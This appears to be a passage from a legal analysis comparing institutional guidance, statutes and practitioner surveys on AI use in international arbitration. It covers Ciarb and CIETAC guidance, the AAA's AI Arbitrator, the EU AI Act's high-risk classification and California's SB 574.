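The final text of April 2024 largely adopted the sceptics' position. Daily Jus' *Navigating AI Disclosure in Arbitration* (2025) quotes it as saying that disclosure "is not necessary as a general" matter, and participants decide the question case by case. Both camps can use this episode, because it shows that the drafters of guidance can respond quickly to criticism and that the practitioners who would have to make the disclosures had considerable influence over the result.

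The SCC Arbitration Institute's *Guide to the use of artificial intelligence* (2024) is only a few pages long, and any agreement between the parties overrides it. It encourages tribunals to disclose when they use AI to research facts or law, or to apply the law to the facts, but makes no comparable request of the parties. Its only flat prohibition is on tribunals handing over the decision, or the reasoning behind it, "to anyone or anything".

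China's CIETAC followed with provisional guidelines on 18 July 2025, which Pinsent Masons describes as the first from a major arbitral institution in the Asia-Pacific region. Clifford Chance's *CIETAC Issues APAC's First Guidelines on Use of AI in Arbitration* explains that they are recommendations and not part of CIETAC's rules. The parties' agreement on AI prevails unless the law provides or the tribunal decides otherwise. This gives the tribunal more discretion than at the ICC, where its measures may not contradict the parties' agreement. CIETAC also encourages the use of its own digital platform, which includes AI transcription.

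The most detailed text is the *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025) from the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb), a professional body based in London. The table compares it with the other three.

| Text | How it takes effect | Disclosure | Delegation | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMC, April 2024 | The parties agree to it, or a tribunal or institution adopts it | Not needed as a general matter; case by case | Arbitrators keep the decision | A model clause for procedural orders |
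| SCC Arbitration Institute, October 2024 | Guidance for SCC cases, below any party agreement | Tribunals encouraged to disclose AI use on facts and law | Neither the decision nor the reasoning | None |
| CIETAC, July 2025 | Recommendations outside the rules | Tribunals invite the parties' views on a protocol where necessary | Tribunals analyse the case and write the reasons themselves | Encourages parties to write their own clause |
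| Ciarb, updated September 2025 | The parties agree to it, or the tribunal orders it | Tribunals may order parties to disclose, and should consult them on their own use | Arbitrators keep the decision and avoid delegating analysis that could influence it | An agreement and two procedural orders |

The four texts agree on delegation but differ on disclosure. This fits the view that a rulebook could safely ban delegating the decision, and it explains why those drafting guidance want to keep disclosure flexible.

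Under the Ciarb guideline, a tribunal may require disclosure of AI use where it could affect the evidence or the outcome. The tribunal first consults the parties and then specifies which kinds of AI the duty covers, who must be told and by when. A party that hides its use risks an adverse inference or an order to pay costs. The tribunal may not regulate a party's private use of AI if that use does not interfere with the proceedings and the local courts would generally allow it. Rehearsing a cross-examination with AI would normally count as private use.

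Ciarb's templates put these ideas into text that a tribunal can copy. The short order is a single sentence under which everyone in the case "shall be guided by" the guideline. The long order sets a procedure for "High Risk AI Use", meaning any use that threatens confidentiality, data security or the integrity of the case, or that might give a machine influence over the award. A party that uses AI in this way must promptly name the tool, identify the passages the tool drafted and certify that no confidential information leaked. The other side then has seven days to comment. A tribunal that plans such a use must give notice and allow fourteen days for written briefs, and either party can ask for a hearing. If the tribunal does not issue a decision within fourteen days of that hearing, it may not use the tool.

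The order leaves the list of high-risk uses blank, so the tribunal still has to decide the hardest question, which is what belongs on that list. This is consistent with the case-by-case approach, but a busy arbitrator may have wanted the list filled in.

The guideline also contains three different rules on arbitrators' own use of AI. Under the main text, arbitrators should give up a tool if the parties disagree about it, which in effect gives each party a veto. The template agreement allows arbitrators to use any tool they consider appropriate if they disclose it beforehand. Under the long order, the tribunal hears the objections and may then go ahead anyway. The template agreement gives priority to the guideline where the two conflict, but the veto paragraph gives way to whatever the parties have agreed, so it is unclear which of those two rules prevails.

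The advice on delegation has a similar problem. Under it, arbitrators should avoid delegating tasks such as legal research to AI if the result "could influence procedural or substantive decisions". Research that cannot influence a decision is of no use to an arbitrator, so read literally, this excludes AI research altogether, even though the guidance's preceding paragraph supports tools that improve the quality of decisions. A tribunal that spots these conflicts can fix them in a line of its order, but if the same text were a default in a rulebook, the conflicts would affect every case until the next edition.

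### How the Bar Association's evidence rules spread

Supporters of guidance have a strong precedent in the International Bar Association (IBA) rules on the taking of evidence in international arbitration, which cover documents, witnesses and experts. Despite their name, the rules are soft law. They offer a compromise between American lawyers, who expect to demand large quantities of the other side's documents, and continental lawyers, who expect to hand over very few. A party may ask for a specific document or a narrow category of documents, and must explain why the documents are relevant to the case and material to its outcome.

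In 2012 Queen Mary University of London and the law firm White & Case surveyed practitioners. Respondents reported that the IBA rules were used in 60% of their arbitrations, as guidelines in 53% and as binding rules in 7%. So the rules were common practice, but in almost nine out of ten cases that used them, the tribunal or the parties preferred to treat them as guidelines.

The IBA rules spread through procedural orders. A tribunal writes in its first procedural order that the rules will guide it, and the lawyers draft their document requests to match. They use the same format in their next case, where a new tribunal finds both sides already using it. Over time, the IBA test for document requests appears in other bodies' texts. The ICC's note advises tribunals to limit requests to material that is "relevant and material to the outcome of the case", which is nearly the IBA's wording. Ciarb's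 one-sentence order works in the same way as these procedural orders.

There are two reasons to doubt that AI guidance will repeat this success. First, the success came slowly. The IBA published its first evidence rules in 1983, almost thirty years before the survey. More importantly, evidence comes up in every contested case. Each side wants documents from the other and has to ask for them, so the tribunal needs some rule and uses the best-known one. But a lawyer or arbitrator can use AI without anyone else finding out, and an entire case can pass without the subject coming up.

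### Consent in its purest form

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has gone furthest in asking for consent. In November 2025 it launched an AI Arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties are willing to have decided on documents alone. Both parties must choose it. If either refuses, a human arbitrator takes the case.

The AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 of its construction awards. The system first organises the submissions and summarises each side's claims, and the parties can correct the summary. It then assesses the claims and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it where necessary and issues the award.

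The three tiers forbid this. Assessing claims and generating reasons are decisional tasks, and according to Wolters Kluwer, consent cannot make it permissible to delegate them, because the parties gave the mandate to a person. The AAA's approach assumes that the parties may choose a machine-made draft as long as a person makes the final decision. Mondaq's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator* lists advice for arbitrators that is consistent with this approach, such as using AI as a support rather than a substitute and disclosing its use when it materially affects the process or the reasoning.

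The main question is whether someone who starts from a finished draft still decides independently. Ciarb warns of "cognitive inertia" in arbitrators who rely on AI, and a reviewer has little reason to question a well-written award on a small claim. A reviewer would be in a better position if they read the invoices before the draft. But human arbitrators already work from secretaries' drafts of the facts, and the parties in those cases may know less about who wrote what than the AAA's users do.

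Whatever one thinks of the review, the consent is unusually good, because the parties agree to a named system for a narrow class of disputes and know at which step a human takes over. A default that sent all documents-only construction cases to the AI Arbitrator unless a party objected would reach many more companies, including those that copied an arbitration clause and never read the rules. It would also give the losing side a much stronger argument in court. For a change this large, most institutions would probably prefer signed consent, even if it meant handling fewer cases.

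Opt-in also limits what the AAA can learn. Companies that volunteer for an AI Arbitrator are likely to trust the technology already and to have disputes that suit it, so even very positive reviews from them would be weak evidence of how well it would work for everyone else.

### Does guidance really move faster?

The speed argument can be tested against the publication dates of the four sets of rules and five pieces of guidance in the table. Some of the guidance is unrelated to AI, which helps check whether soft law is inherently quick.

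| Text | Kind | Dates | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC arbitration rules | Rules | 2012, 2017, 2021, 2026 | 4 to 5 years |
| KCAB International rules | Rules | 2016, 2026 | 10 years |
| LCIA rules | Rules | 2020, 2027 (expected) | 7 years |
| JAMS rules for AI disputes | Rules | April 2024, June 2024 | 2 months |
| IBA evidence rules | Guidance | 1999, 2010, 2020 | 10 to 11 years |
| ICC report on controlling time and costs | Guidance | 2012, revision under way in 2026 | 14 years or more |
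| SVAMC guidelines | Guidance | Draft August 2023, final April 2024 | 8 months |
| Ciarb guideline | Guidance | First half of 2025, September 2025 | Months |
| AI guidance for judges in England and Wales | Guidance | Updated annually | 1 year |

Wolters Kluwer's "five years" is accurate for the ICC, though its rules have historically changed less often. According to Hill Dickinson's *ICC Arbitration Rules 2026*, the ICC has revised them fourteen times since the first version in 1922, or about once every seven years. Texts on AI have been revised much more often. The one for judges in England and Wales is updated yearly, according to Mondaq's *Practical Realities of AI in International IP Arbitration*.

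But the table shows that a set of rules is revised most often and a piece of guidance least often. The IBA's evidence rules, the great success of soft law, change about half as often as the ICC's rulebook. Guidance on AI has been quick because its drafters were in a hurry, and that urgency may not last.

Who has to approve a change matters more. At the ICC, the President and the Secretary General must consult the Commission and then get the ICC's Executive Board to approve any amendment to the rules. A guidance note needs only the approval of the Bureau, a small group made up of the Court's President, its Vice-Presidents and the Secretary General. KCAB International faces a stricter requirement than the ICC, because Korea's Chief Justice must approve its rules. JAMS can amend its rules without notice, which allowed it to issue two versions in two months. An institution that wanted to set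 or change defaults quickly could therefore copy JAMS, or put the detail in an annex that a smaller body can change.

The ICC's experience also shows that the easier route does not guarantee up-to-date guidance. On its *Practice notes, Forms and Checklists* page, the ICC promises updates when practice develops, but the current note has the same date as the rules, 1 June 2026, and offers tribunals no technique for AI. The task force was still gathering information nearly ten months after its first meeting. At the pace of change Wolters Kluwer gives, the technology would have changed about twice in that time.

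Speed also matters more for some provisions than for others. A list of approved tools would be out of date within months, but a ban on delegating the decision and a duty to check citations should last for decades. Updates to the guidance for English and Welsh judges have likewise added new definitions but left the general definition of AI unchanged. The argument from speed supports using guidance for provisions that change quickly, but it is not a reason to keep stable ones out of a rulebook.

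Frequent updates also create a small problem. Ciarb's template order refers to the guideline by its year, 2025, but Ciarb revised the text that September. A tribunal that copied the order word for word has not specified which version should guide the parties.

### Parties who never raise the subject

The sensor companies added nothing to their clause, and nothing suggests that they would look up a guideline from Silicon Valley. If guidance binds only those who adopt it, it may mainly reach careful lawyers who would have behaved well without it.

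Ciarb encourages arbitrators to ask for the parties' views on AI, at the first case management conference or later, if the arbitration agreement does not cover AI and the parties have not mentioned it. CIETAC also wants tribunals to invite comments where necessary. An ICC tribunal already has an occasion to ask, because it must hold its first conference within thirty days of receiving the file. Under this approach, the parties do not need to know about the guidance as long as the arbitrator does.

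This moves the problem from the parties to the arbitrators, which is an improvement because there are fewer arbitrators, they hear many cases, and many belong to the bodies that write the guidelines. But the advice to raise the subject is itself guidance, so it works only on arbitrators who have read it and agree with it. Like KCAB International's Article 16.5, it does little about arbitrators who would rather not discuss their own use of AI.

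Experience with another optional step is discouraging. Tribunals in the ICC's expedited cases can choose whether to draw up terms of reference, a document that sets out the claims and issues. Jones Day's *The 2026 Revisions to the ICC Arbitration Rules Enter Into Force* (2026) reports that tribunals did so in fewer than 25 of more than 1,000 cases, or under 2.5%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to guidance on AI, because terms of reference take real work and many tribunals had good reason to skip them, whereas a question about AI takes two minutes. Still, the low rate suggests that tribunals seldom take a step just because it is allowed.

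The best repair is to put the guidance where arbitrators will see it without looking for it. The ICC already does this for personal data by publishing a model clause that tribunals can include in the first procedural order when they think data protection law applies. Its Secretariat also supplies model documents, such as procedural timetables. If those models included a paragraph on AI, with the three tiers and a blank for the parties' changes, many arbitrators would leave it in, and the sensor companies would have an AI rule although neither had asked for one. The rule would bind them because the tribunal ordered it, so the ICC's paragraph would formally still be guidance. In practice, though, it would be a default for arbitrators rather than for the parties, since it would apply unless the arbitrator deleted it.

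## The case for mandatory law

A mandatory statute removes the freedom to choose a different rule, which defaults, guidance and model orders all preserve. The case for such a statute is strongest where others would bear the consequences of that choice.

Suppose the two sensor companies agree that the tribunal may use a model to score each witness for credibility. One witness is an engineer who left the supplier years ago. She never signed the contract, and she could lose work if the tribunal finds that she lied. A default ban on scoring would not protect her, because the two companies can lift it without asking her, but a mandatory statute could.

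Opt-outs can also leave weaker parties unprotected. A small subcontractor might sign a large builder's standard contract, in which one line allows the tribunal to use any AI tool without notice. That line removes the institution's default, and the subcontractor may never learn that the default existed. Ayres and Gertner, who built the theory of penalty defaults, accepted mandatory rules to protect people outside the contract and parties to it who cannot protect themselves.

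The other advantage of mandatory law is enforcement. A party usually has to notice a breach of the rulebook and object in time, and it sees only its own case. A public authority can demand a vendor's records and compare many cases. Courts can also punish misconduct publicly. In December 2025 the Abu Dhabi Global Market Court ordered a law firm that had cited AI-generated authorities to pay AED 282,508 (about US$77,000). Pavitra Singh and Sambhav Sharma describe the case in Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* and warn that the confidentiality of arbitration may hide such conduct completely.

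These arguments are weaker when both parties are well-advised companies and their dispute affects nobody else. Much of commercial arbitration fits that description, so a statute governing it needs a better reason than the weakness of one party.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act is a product-safety law. It sorts AI systems by intended purpose and imposes the heaviest duties short of a ban on those it calls high-risk. Point 8(a) of Annex III covers systems meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. It also covers systems meant for similar use in alternative dispute resolution (ADR) if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. An arbitral award has such effects, but a mediator's non-binding suggestion does not. *Clashing Frameworks* (2025) observes that the Act does not distinguish among types of ADR.

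The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that the high-risk category includes arbitration. Under the guidelines, a provider cannot avoid this classification by adding a human reviewer. The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, which drafts awards for a person to revise, would therefore be high-risk if the association offered it in the EU. The system would still be legal, but its maker would have to manage risks, document the system and design it for human oversight, and could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking these rules.

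The Act assigns the duties mainly to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority in professional work. For a tool like the AI Arbitrator, Wolters Kluwer treats the institution as the provider and the human who reviews the draft as the deployer. If an institution only buys a drafting tool for its arbitrators, the vendor would normally be the provider.

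An arbitrator who pastes the submissions into a general chatbot is harder to classify. The provider defines a system's intended purpose, and a company selling a general assistant may never have mentioned arbitration. Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk is treated as its new provider, with all the duties that follow. Treating an individual arbitrator with a chatbot subscription as a provider would be odd, but the text arguably allows it.

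Commercial arbitration institutions are worried that the draft guidelines count them among the "ADR bodies" whose systems the Act covers, although an institution administers cases and a tribunal decides them. The SCC Arbitration Institute (2026) and other institutions sent the European Commission a joint letter about this. Appleton (2026), in *EU AI Act High Risk Guidelines Consultation Letter*, urged the Commission to keep arbitration within the classification. Wolters Kluwer argues that the duties should depend on the task a system performs, since a test based on status could exempt an institution that calls itself a mere administrator. That seems right, because a status test could also miss a sole arbitrator who works without any institution and uses the same software.

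The Act leaves out much that matters in an arbitration. Under the draft, tools meant for parties and their lawyers fall outside point 8(a), so a tool that fills a lawyer's brief with invented citations is not high-risk under that point. The Act's notice rule is also narrow. Deployers of high-risk systems that help make decisions about natural persons must tell those persons. The sensor companies are not natural persons, so the rule would not require a tribunal to tell them if it drafted their award with a high-risk tool.

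Consumers get more protection. 2025 amendments to the EU's directive on consumer alternative dispute resolution give parties the right to know if the decision-making process uses automated means and to request human review of the outcome. These safeguards apply even if the software does not count as AI.

### Which tasks are high-risk

Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider exempt a system that falls within Annex III if it meets one of four conditions:

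- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents;
- it improves the result of a finished human activity, for instance by polishing the style of a text;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a finished human assessment without proper human review;
- it does preparatory work, such as indexing files.

The provider makes this assessment itself. The exemption is never available for a system that profiles natural persons by automatically evaluating their reliability, behaviour or other personal aspects. A tool that scored the engineer's credibility would therefore be very unlikely to qualify.

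The European Commission's draft applies these tests to worked examples. The examples concern courts, but the draft carries them over to ADR.

| Task | Position under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Drafting a decision or its reasons | High-risk |
| Analysing the facts of a case and suggesting which precedents apply | High-risk |
| Sorting incoming claims by type of case | Exempt as a narrow or preparatory task |
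| Searching and summarising published judgments | Exempt as a narrow procedural task |
| Checking a finished draft against the file for overlooked facts | Exempt as an improvement of human work |
| Building a chronology from the evidence | Outside point 8(a) |
| Transcribing a hearing | Outside point 8(a) |

Wolters Kluwer regards the line in the European Commission's draft as "identical" to the one it draws from the ICC's rules on tribunal secretaries. Both restrict the drafting of reasons and leave transcription unrestricted, but they differ on tasks in between. Wolters Kluwer would have arbitrators disclose and verify an AI chronology, while the Commission leaves chronologies out. Wolters Kluwer also treats retrieval as mechanical, whereas under the draft a search tool becomes high-risk once it selects precedents by analysing the facts of the case.

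According to the draft, the classification of a transcription tool could change if the tool also summarises or selects the key arguments. In the earlier example, a tool that summarises the forty witness statements for the tribunal is therefore probably high-risk, but one that turns them into a chronology is not. This distinction is hard to defend, because building a chronology also requires deciding which events to leave out.

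The draft sensibly requires providers to assess linked components as one system if together they influence a decision. A vendor therefore cannot split an award-drafting agent into a transcriber, a sorter and a writer and claim an exemption for the first two.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the European Commission's guidelines will not be binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the last word, though national authorities will probably follow the guidelines. The Commission missed its deadline of 2 February 2026, published a draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. It does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. Wolters Kluwer expected one by the end of the year.

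In June 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that postponed the high-risk duties for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems embedded in products, the duties apply from 2 August 2028, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026). The classification is already law, but providers of award-drafting software have another year before the duties apply.

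### India's draft and its unnamed tribunals

On 3 June 2026, a committee of the Supreme Court of India published a much broader draft for comment, *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026). The strictest of its 57 regulations is Regulation 20, a list of prohibitions that no authority may relax. Courts may not base an outcome solely on AI output, use AI to score the credibility of parties or witnesses, or use an undisclosed or unexplainable system where it may materially affect someone's rights.

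Mandatory law can push institutions to use AI as well as restrict their use of it. Other provisions allow courts to use approved AI systems for legal research, translation and summaries, and create a presumption in favour of responsible adoption. A court that refuses to permit a tool must record its reasons in writing.

The draft also lets a party harmed by a prohibited use apply to the court where the use occurred, and it requires officials to report every violation to a committee that can suspend the system. The engineer would benefit from the ban on credibility scoring, but she is a witness and only parties can apply to the court, so she would have to rely on the reporting duty or on other laws.

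The draft probably does not apply to arbitration. It defines "Court" to include "Tribunals and statutory Commissions performing adjudicatory functions", and arbitral tribunals do adjudicate, but it never mentions arbitration. It also places each tribunal under a court's AI committee and gives it a chairperson or president with administrative authority. That structure suits India's permanent public tribunals, such as the National Company Law Tribunal, but not three arbitrators whom two companies appoint for one case.

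These rules would still apply when an arbitration led to court proceedings. If the losing party asked an Indian court to annul an award, its lawyers would have to certify any AI assistance in their court papers, even if they had said nothing about AI during the arbitration. The judge could then ask which system they used and how they checked its output.

Singh and Sharma argue that arbitration should not adopt the draft wholesale. A court is a single public institution, whereas in arbitration the lawyers, the tribunal and the institution use AI for different purposes and owe different duties. This is a good objection to copying the text, but they understate how much the draft covers lawyers' use of AI. They mention only a disclosure rule for AI output offered as evidence, while Regulation 43 also requires disclosure for any pleading or document that a party or its lawyer prepared with an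 AI tool.

The regulations were still a draft in late November 2026, according to Jagran (2026), a Hindi-language news site. The Supreme Court had already acted against misuse without them. On 2 July it condemned two company-law tribunals for relying on material invented by AI "as if it were a precedent", as Singh and Sharma report.

### California's ban on delegation

California has gone further than India, because its rule specifically mentions arbitrators and is already law. The state enacted Senate Bill 574 on 30 September 2026 (text in CalMatters' *SB 574*, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney AI Guardrail Bill Advances to Newsom's Desk* called it a first-in-the-nation measure and reported that both chambers passed it unanimously. California bills of this kind usually take effect on 1 January of the following year, according to GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026).

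The bill adds a section on arbitrators to the Code of Civil Procedure. It bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to a generative AI tool. It also bars them from relying on AI-generated information outside the record without first telling the parties and, as far as practical, letting them comment. The section makes no exception for parties who agree otherwise.

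This creates a serious problem for the AI Arbitrator. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026) concluded from an earlier version of the bill that the tool could not be used in California-based cases, and Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* predicted that it would become "virtually unusable" there. Legislators later shortened the section but kept the ban on delegating any part of the decision. Because the system assesses the claims and writes the reasons before the human arbitrator reads the draft, the association could only weakly defend it by replying that the arbitrator decides afresh.

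The ban denies parties a faster process even if they knowingly chose it. The association estimates that its system would resolve a small construction case without live witnesses in 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. The law clearly covers this open use of AI, but only arguably covers an arbitrator who privately asks a chatbot to summarise the witness statements. That arbitrator might argue that the summary comes from the record and needs no disclosure, though a court might well reject this, especially if the summary shaped the decision.

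California's law is also weak on enforcement, which was supposed to be an advantage of statute. Reed Smith found no penalties for arbitrators in the earlier version, and the enacted section has none either. Another part of the bill allows complaints against dispute resolution providers certified by the State Bar, but certification is voluntary. The main deterrent is again that a court might annul the award.

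Lawyers in California face clearer duties. They may not put confidential information into a generative AI system unless access is limited to people bound to protect it, and they must take reasonable steps to verify its output. Both duties concern the practice of law in general, so they should cover arbitration. The duty to disclose AI use, however, covers only documents submitted to a court. A lawyer must therefore check the citations in a brief to an arbitrator but does not have to disclose that AI drafted it.

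### Statutes that parties can leave

A legislature doesn't have to choose between a ban and silence. Statutes often set defaults, and two recent ones have very different altering rules.

The UK's Arbitration Act 2025 settles which country's law governs an arbitration agreement, which can differ from the law governing the rest of the contract. IBA Global Insight describes the new rule as a default under which the law of the seat applies unless the parties agree otherwise. The Act requires that agreement to be express, and a general choice of law for the main contract is not enough. If the sensor companies had chosen London as the seat and written "this contract is governed by Korean law", English law would still govern their arbitration agreement unless they also named another law specifically for it.

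The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains both a default rule and a mandatory one for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Under Article 4, the default, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for mining unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. The rights holder needs nobody's agreement to do so, but must act before the copying and, for material online, use a machine-readable form such as metadata. The mandatory rule covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions. Article 3 lets them mine works for scientific research, and Article 7 makes contract terms to the contrary unenforceable.

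| | UK rule on the arbitration agreement | EU rule on text and data mining |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The law of the seat applies | Mining is allowed |
| Who can opt out | Both parties together | The rights holder alone |
| Form | Express agreement on the law of the arbitration agreement | Express reservation, for online content by means such as machine-readable text |

An AI rule could take either form. Under the British form, an arbitrator could not use AI to assess evidence unless both parties expressly allowed it. Under the copyright form, the arbitrator could use it unless one party objected in advance. The second form gives each party a veto but protects only those who know they have to object.

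A statutory default would also cover cases that no institution administers and cases under rulebooks that do not mention AI. But arbitration rules count as the parties' own agreement, so if the statute applied merely "unless the parties agree otherwise", an institution could override it for thousands of contracts by adding one sentence to its rulebook. Requiring express agreement might prevent this, depending on whether courts treat a rulebook the parties never read as express agreement. A legislature that wanted to be sure could require the parties to write the opt-out into their own contract.

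### Slow, local and soon out of date

Legislation is not inherently slow, though there is good evidence that it can be. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for award-drafting systems will apply forty months later if the date holds. More than 110 EU-based businesses lobbied for a two-year pause, largely because guidance and technical standards were missing, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026). In California, by contrast, SB 574 became law about a year after the American Arbitration Association's September 2025 announcement of its AI system, which an analysis by the California Legislature cites. Most arbitral rulebooks change more slowly than that. The EU was slow partly because it tried to regulate the whole design of a product, while California wrote one short section.

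The territorial objection is more damaging, because a mandatory rule that depends on the seat is easier to avoid than its supporters claim. Parties can often just choose another seat, as with the Korean disclosure statute imagined earlier. The builder who drafts the subcontractor's form can put the seat outside California in the same sentence that allows any AI tool.

The AI Act is harder to escape because it does not depend on the seat. It applies to providers that sell into the EU, to deployers based there, and to providers and deployers elsewhere if their system's output is used in the EU. If a tribunal in Seoul used a drafting tool and the Korean buyer then enforced the award against the supplier in Germany, the supplier could argue that the output was used in the EU, though it is uncertain whether a court would agree. Vendors may also prefer to build one compliant product for every market,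 which would spread the European rule further than any choice of seat.

The last objection is that a statute freezes an early view of the technology. California's law, for example, covers only "generative" AI, defined as systems that can produce synthetic content such as text or images. A model that only outputs a number, such as a claimant's probability of winning, arguably falls outside the law. An arbitrator could then rely on that number without breaching the ban, even though it bears more directly on the decision than a generated summary would.

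Lawmakers can reply that they have built in ways to update the rules. The European Commission can amend the list of high-risk uses without a new act of parliament, under conditions set by the AI Act, and the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) include a section on reviewing that list and the guidelines. The Indian draft provides for periodic review and for changes when the technology develops. SB 574 requires California's Judicial Council to revisit its standard on judges' use of generative AI, but has no similar requirement for the section on arbitrators.

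The drawback of this flexibility is that it moves the important decisions out of the statute. An institution that wants to know whether its chronology tool is high-risk under the AI Act has to consult draft guidelines that do not bind the courts, much as an ICC arbitrator has to consult a guidance note. But a provider that misclassifies its tool may face a regulator as well as an unhappy party.

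## What arbitration users want from AI rules

Anyone who proposes a majoritarian default needs to know what most parties want. The earlier example, in which 600 of 1,000 contracts favoured disclosure, was hypothetical. The best real evidence comes from surveys of people who work in arbitration, and two of these covered AI in some detail.

The larger survey is White & Case and Queen Mary University of London's *2025 International Arbitration Survey* (2025). For it, 2,402 people filled in an online questionnaire between October and December 2024, and a researcher interviewed 117 of them. Lawyers in private practice made up 35% of the respondents, arbitrators 17%, and people who do both jobs about equally 14%. Another 9% worked for arbitral institutions and 8% were academics. Only 10% were in-house lawyers, 7% from the private sector and 3% from government. Anyone with an interest could take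 part, and 27% had been involved in at most two international arbitrations in the previous five years.

The smaller survey is *The Rise of Machine Learning* (2023), by the international law firm BCLP. It drew 221 responses, and 187 people answered the questions on disclosure and regulation. It is also older, and only 28% of its respondents had used ChatGPT professionally. But unlike the larger survey, it asked directly whether people should have to disclose AI use and what form the rules should take. The best figures on those two questions therefore date from the year after ChatGPT came out.

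### Who uses AI

In late 2024, 64% of respondents had used AI for factual or legal research in the previous five years, and 91% expected to do so in the next five. Although 72% had never used AI to draft submissions, 66% expected to do so at least sometimes within five years. If they are right, a general duty to disclose AI use will soon apply to nearly every case, and parties will learn very little from each other's notices because nearly everyone will file one.

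Arbitrators may be slower to take up generative AI. The National Academy of Arbitrators (2025), a North American body of labour arbitrators, found that 13% or 17% of respondents used it in their work as neutrals, depending on which of two questions they answered, perhaps because of the wording or the order. According to Daily Journal's *Reports of my depth are greatly exaggerated*, the most common first reaction to the idea was complete rejection, at 28%. "I do my own work," one wrote. Another 11% mentioned that they were about to retire.

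Attitudes may change as more people use AI. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports on a study with Jus Mundi, a legal research company. Arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't, although concerns remain. Experience may produce this trust, as the title implies, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to use it. Both organisations sell AI products, so they have a reason to prefer the first explanation. If the first explanation is correct, support for restrictions should shrink as use spreads, and rules based on what most users want today may no longer match what most users want later.

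### Which tasks people accept

White & Case and Queen Mary University of London asked whether it is appropriate for arbitrators to use AI to assist with five tasks.

| Task | Appropriate | Not appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating damages, costs and interest | 77% | 23% |
| Summarising submissions or evidence | 66% | 34% |
| Drafting procedural parts of awards and orders | 60% | 40% |
| Assessing the merits or accuracy of submissions or evidence | 31% | 69% |
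| Drafting the reasoning of awards and decisions | 23% | 77% |

Respondents had to assume that the tribunal would oversee the process and review the output. So the 77% who opposed AI-drafted reasoning opposed it even when a human checks the draft, as happens with the AI Arbitrator for construction disputes. The survey didn't cover small claims that both sides had agreed to submit to such a system, and these respondents might have been more lenient about those.

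Two thirds of respondents would let the tribunal use AI to summarise witness statements, so a default ban on this use would go against the majority. The minority has a respectable argument, though. As one interviewee put it, "Summarising the facts is part of the cognitive process of decision-making."

The high approval for using AI to calculate damages is less reliable than it looks. Supporters saw the task as mostly mathematical, but every damages expert the researcher interviewed had profound reservations, because nobody can inspect the method or assumptions behind the tool's figure. These experts earn their living from such calculations, but they also know best where the calculations go wrong.

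Rules written for tribunal secretaries may be too loose for AI, because users seem to trust software somewhat less than a junior lawyer with the same work. In Queen Mary's 2015 survey, 75% of respondents thought it appropriate for secretaries to draft procedural orders and the non-substantive parts of awards. The comparable figure for AI is 60%, though the surveys are ten years apart.

BCLP's 2023 survey covered tasks that lawyers and experts perform. 53% of respondents said that nobody should use AI to generate text for legal submissions, and 58% said the same of expert reports. Far fewer objected to AI for document review (16%), factual summaries (11%) or translation (9%). An institution that banned counsel from drafting with AI because of the 53% would soon have regretted it, since about a year later two thirds of a much larger group expected to draft submissions that way. Expecting to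 use AI isn't the same as approving of it, but people who plan to use a tool are unlikely to want a rule against it.

### Whether people want disclosure

BCLP asked respondents whether they agreed with a series of statements that parties or arbitrators "should be required to disclose" their use of AI. They could also answer that they neither agreed nor disagreed, so the rows below do not add up to 100%.

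| Who would disclose, and for what | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrators, for any purpose | 71% | 15% |
| Parties, for drafting expert reports | 72% | 14% |
| Parties, for document review and production | 65% | 21.5% |
| Parties, for translating documents in the record | 62% | 25% |
| Parties, for factual summaries | 58% | 27% |
| Parties, for legal drafting | 56% | 26% |
| Parties, for document analysis | 50% | 32% |
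| Parties, for any purpose | 47% | 32% |
| Parties, for legal research | 40% | 37% |

Survey respondents wanted to know about AI when its use involves the evidence or the tribunal, and cared much less about how the other side's lawyers do their research. Most wanted to know if a party had used AI to translate a document in the record, and they would presumably want to know if the tribunal had. This is a problem for Wolters Kluwer's three tiers, which put translation among the mechanical tasks an arbitrator need not disclose.

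These percentages are rough. Even if the 187 respondents had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way, so arbitration users as a whole could be evenly split on disclosing AI use in legal drafting, which 56% of respondents supported. The answers are also slightly inconsistent. More respondents agreed that parties should disclose AI use for any purpose (47%) than agreed that they should disclose it for legal research (40%), even though "any purpose" includes legal research. At least 7% therefore contradicted themselves or read "any purpose" loosely.

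The wording of the questions is a further difficulty, because people tend to agree with statements in a questionnaire. For one rule, two surveys allow a check. BCLP found that 74% agreed that arbitrators should *not* use AI to formulate or draft the adjudicatory parts of an award, meaning the findings on fact and law. The larger survey put the question the other way round, and 77% answered that AI drafting of the reasoning was inappropriate. A tendency to agree would have raised opposition in the first survey and lowered it in the second, but the two results are close, so the opposition is probably genuine.

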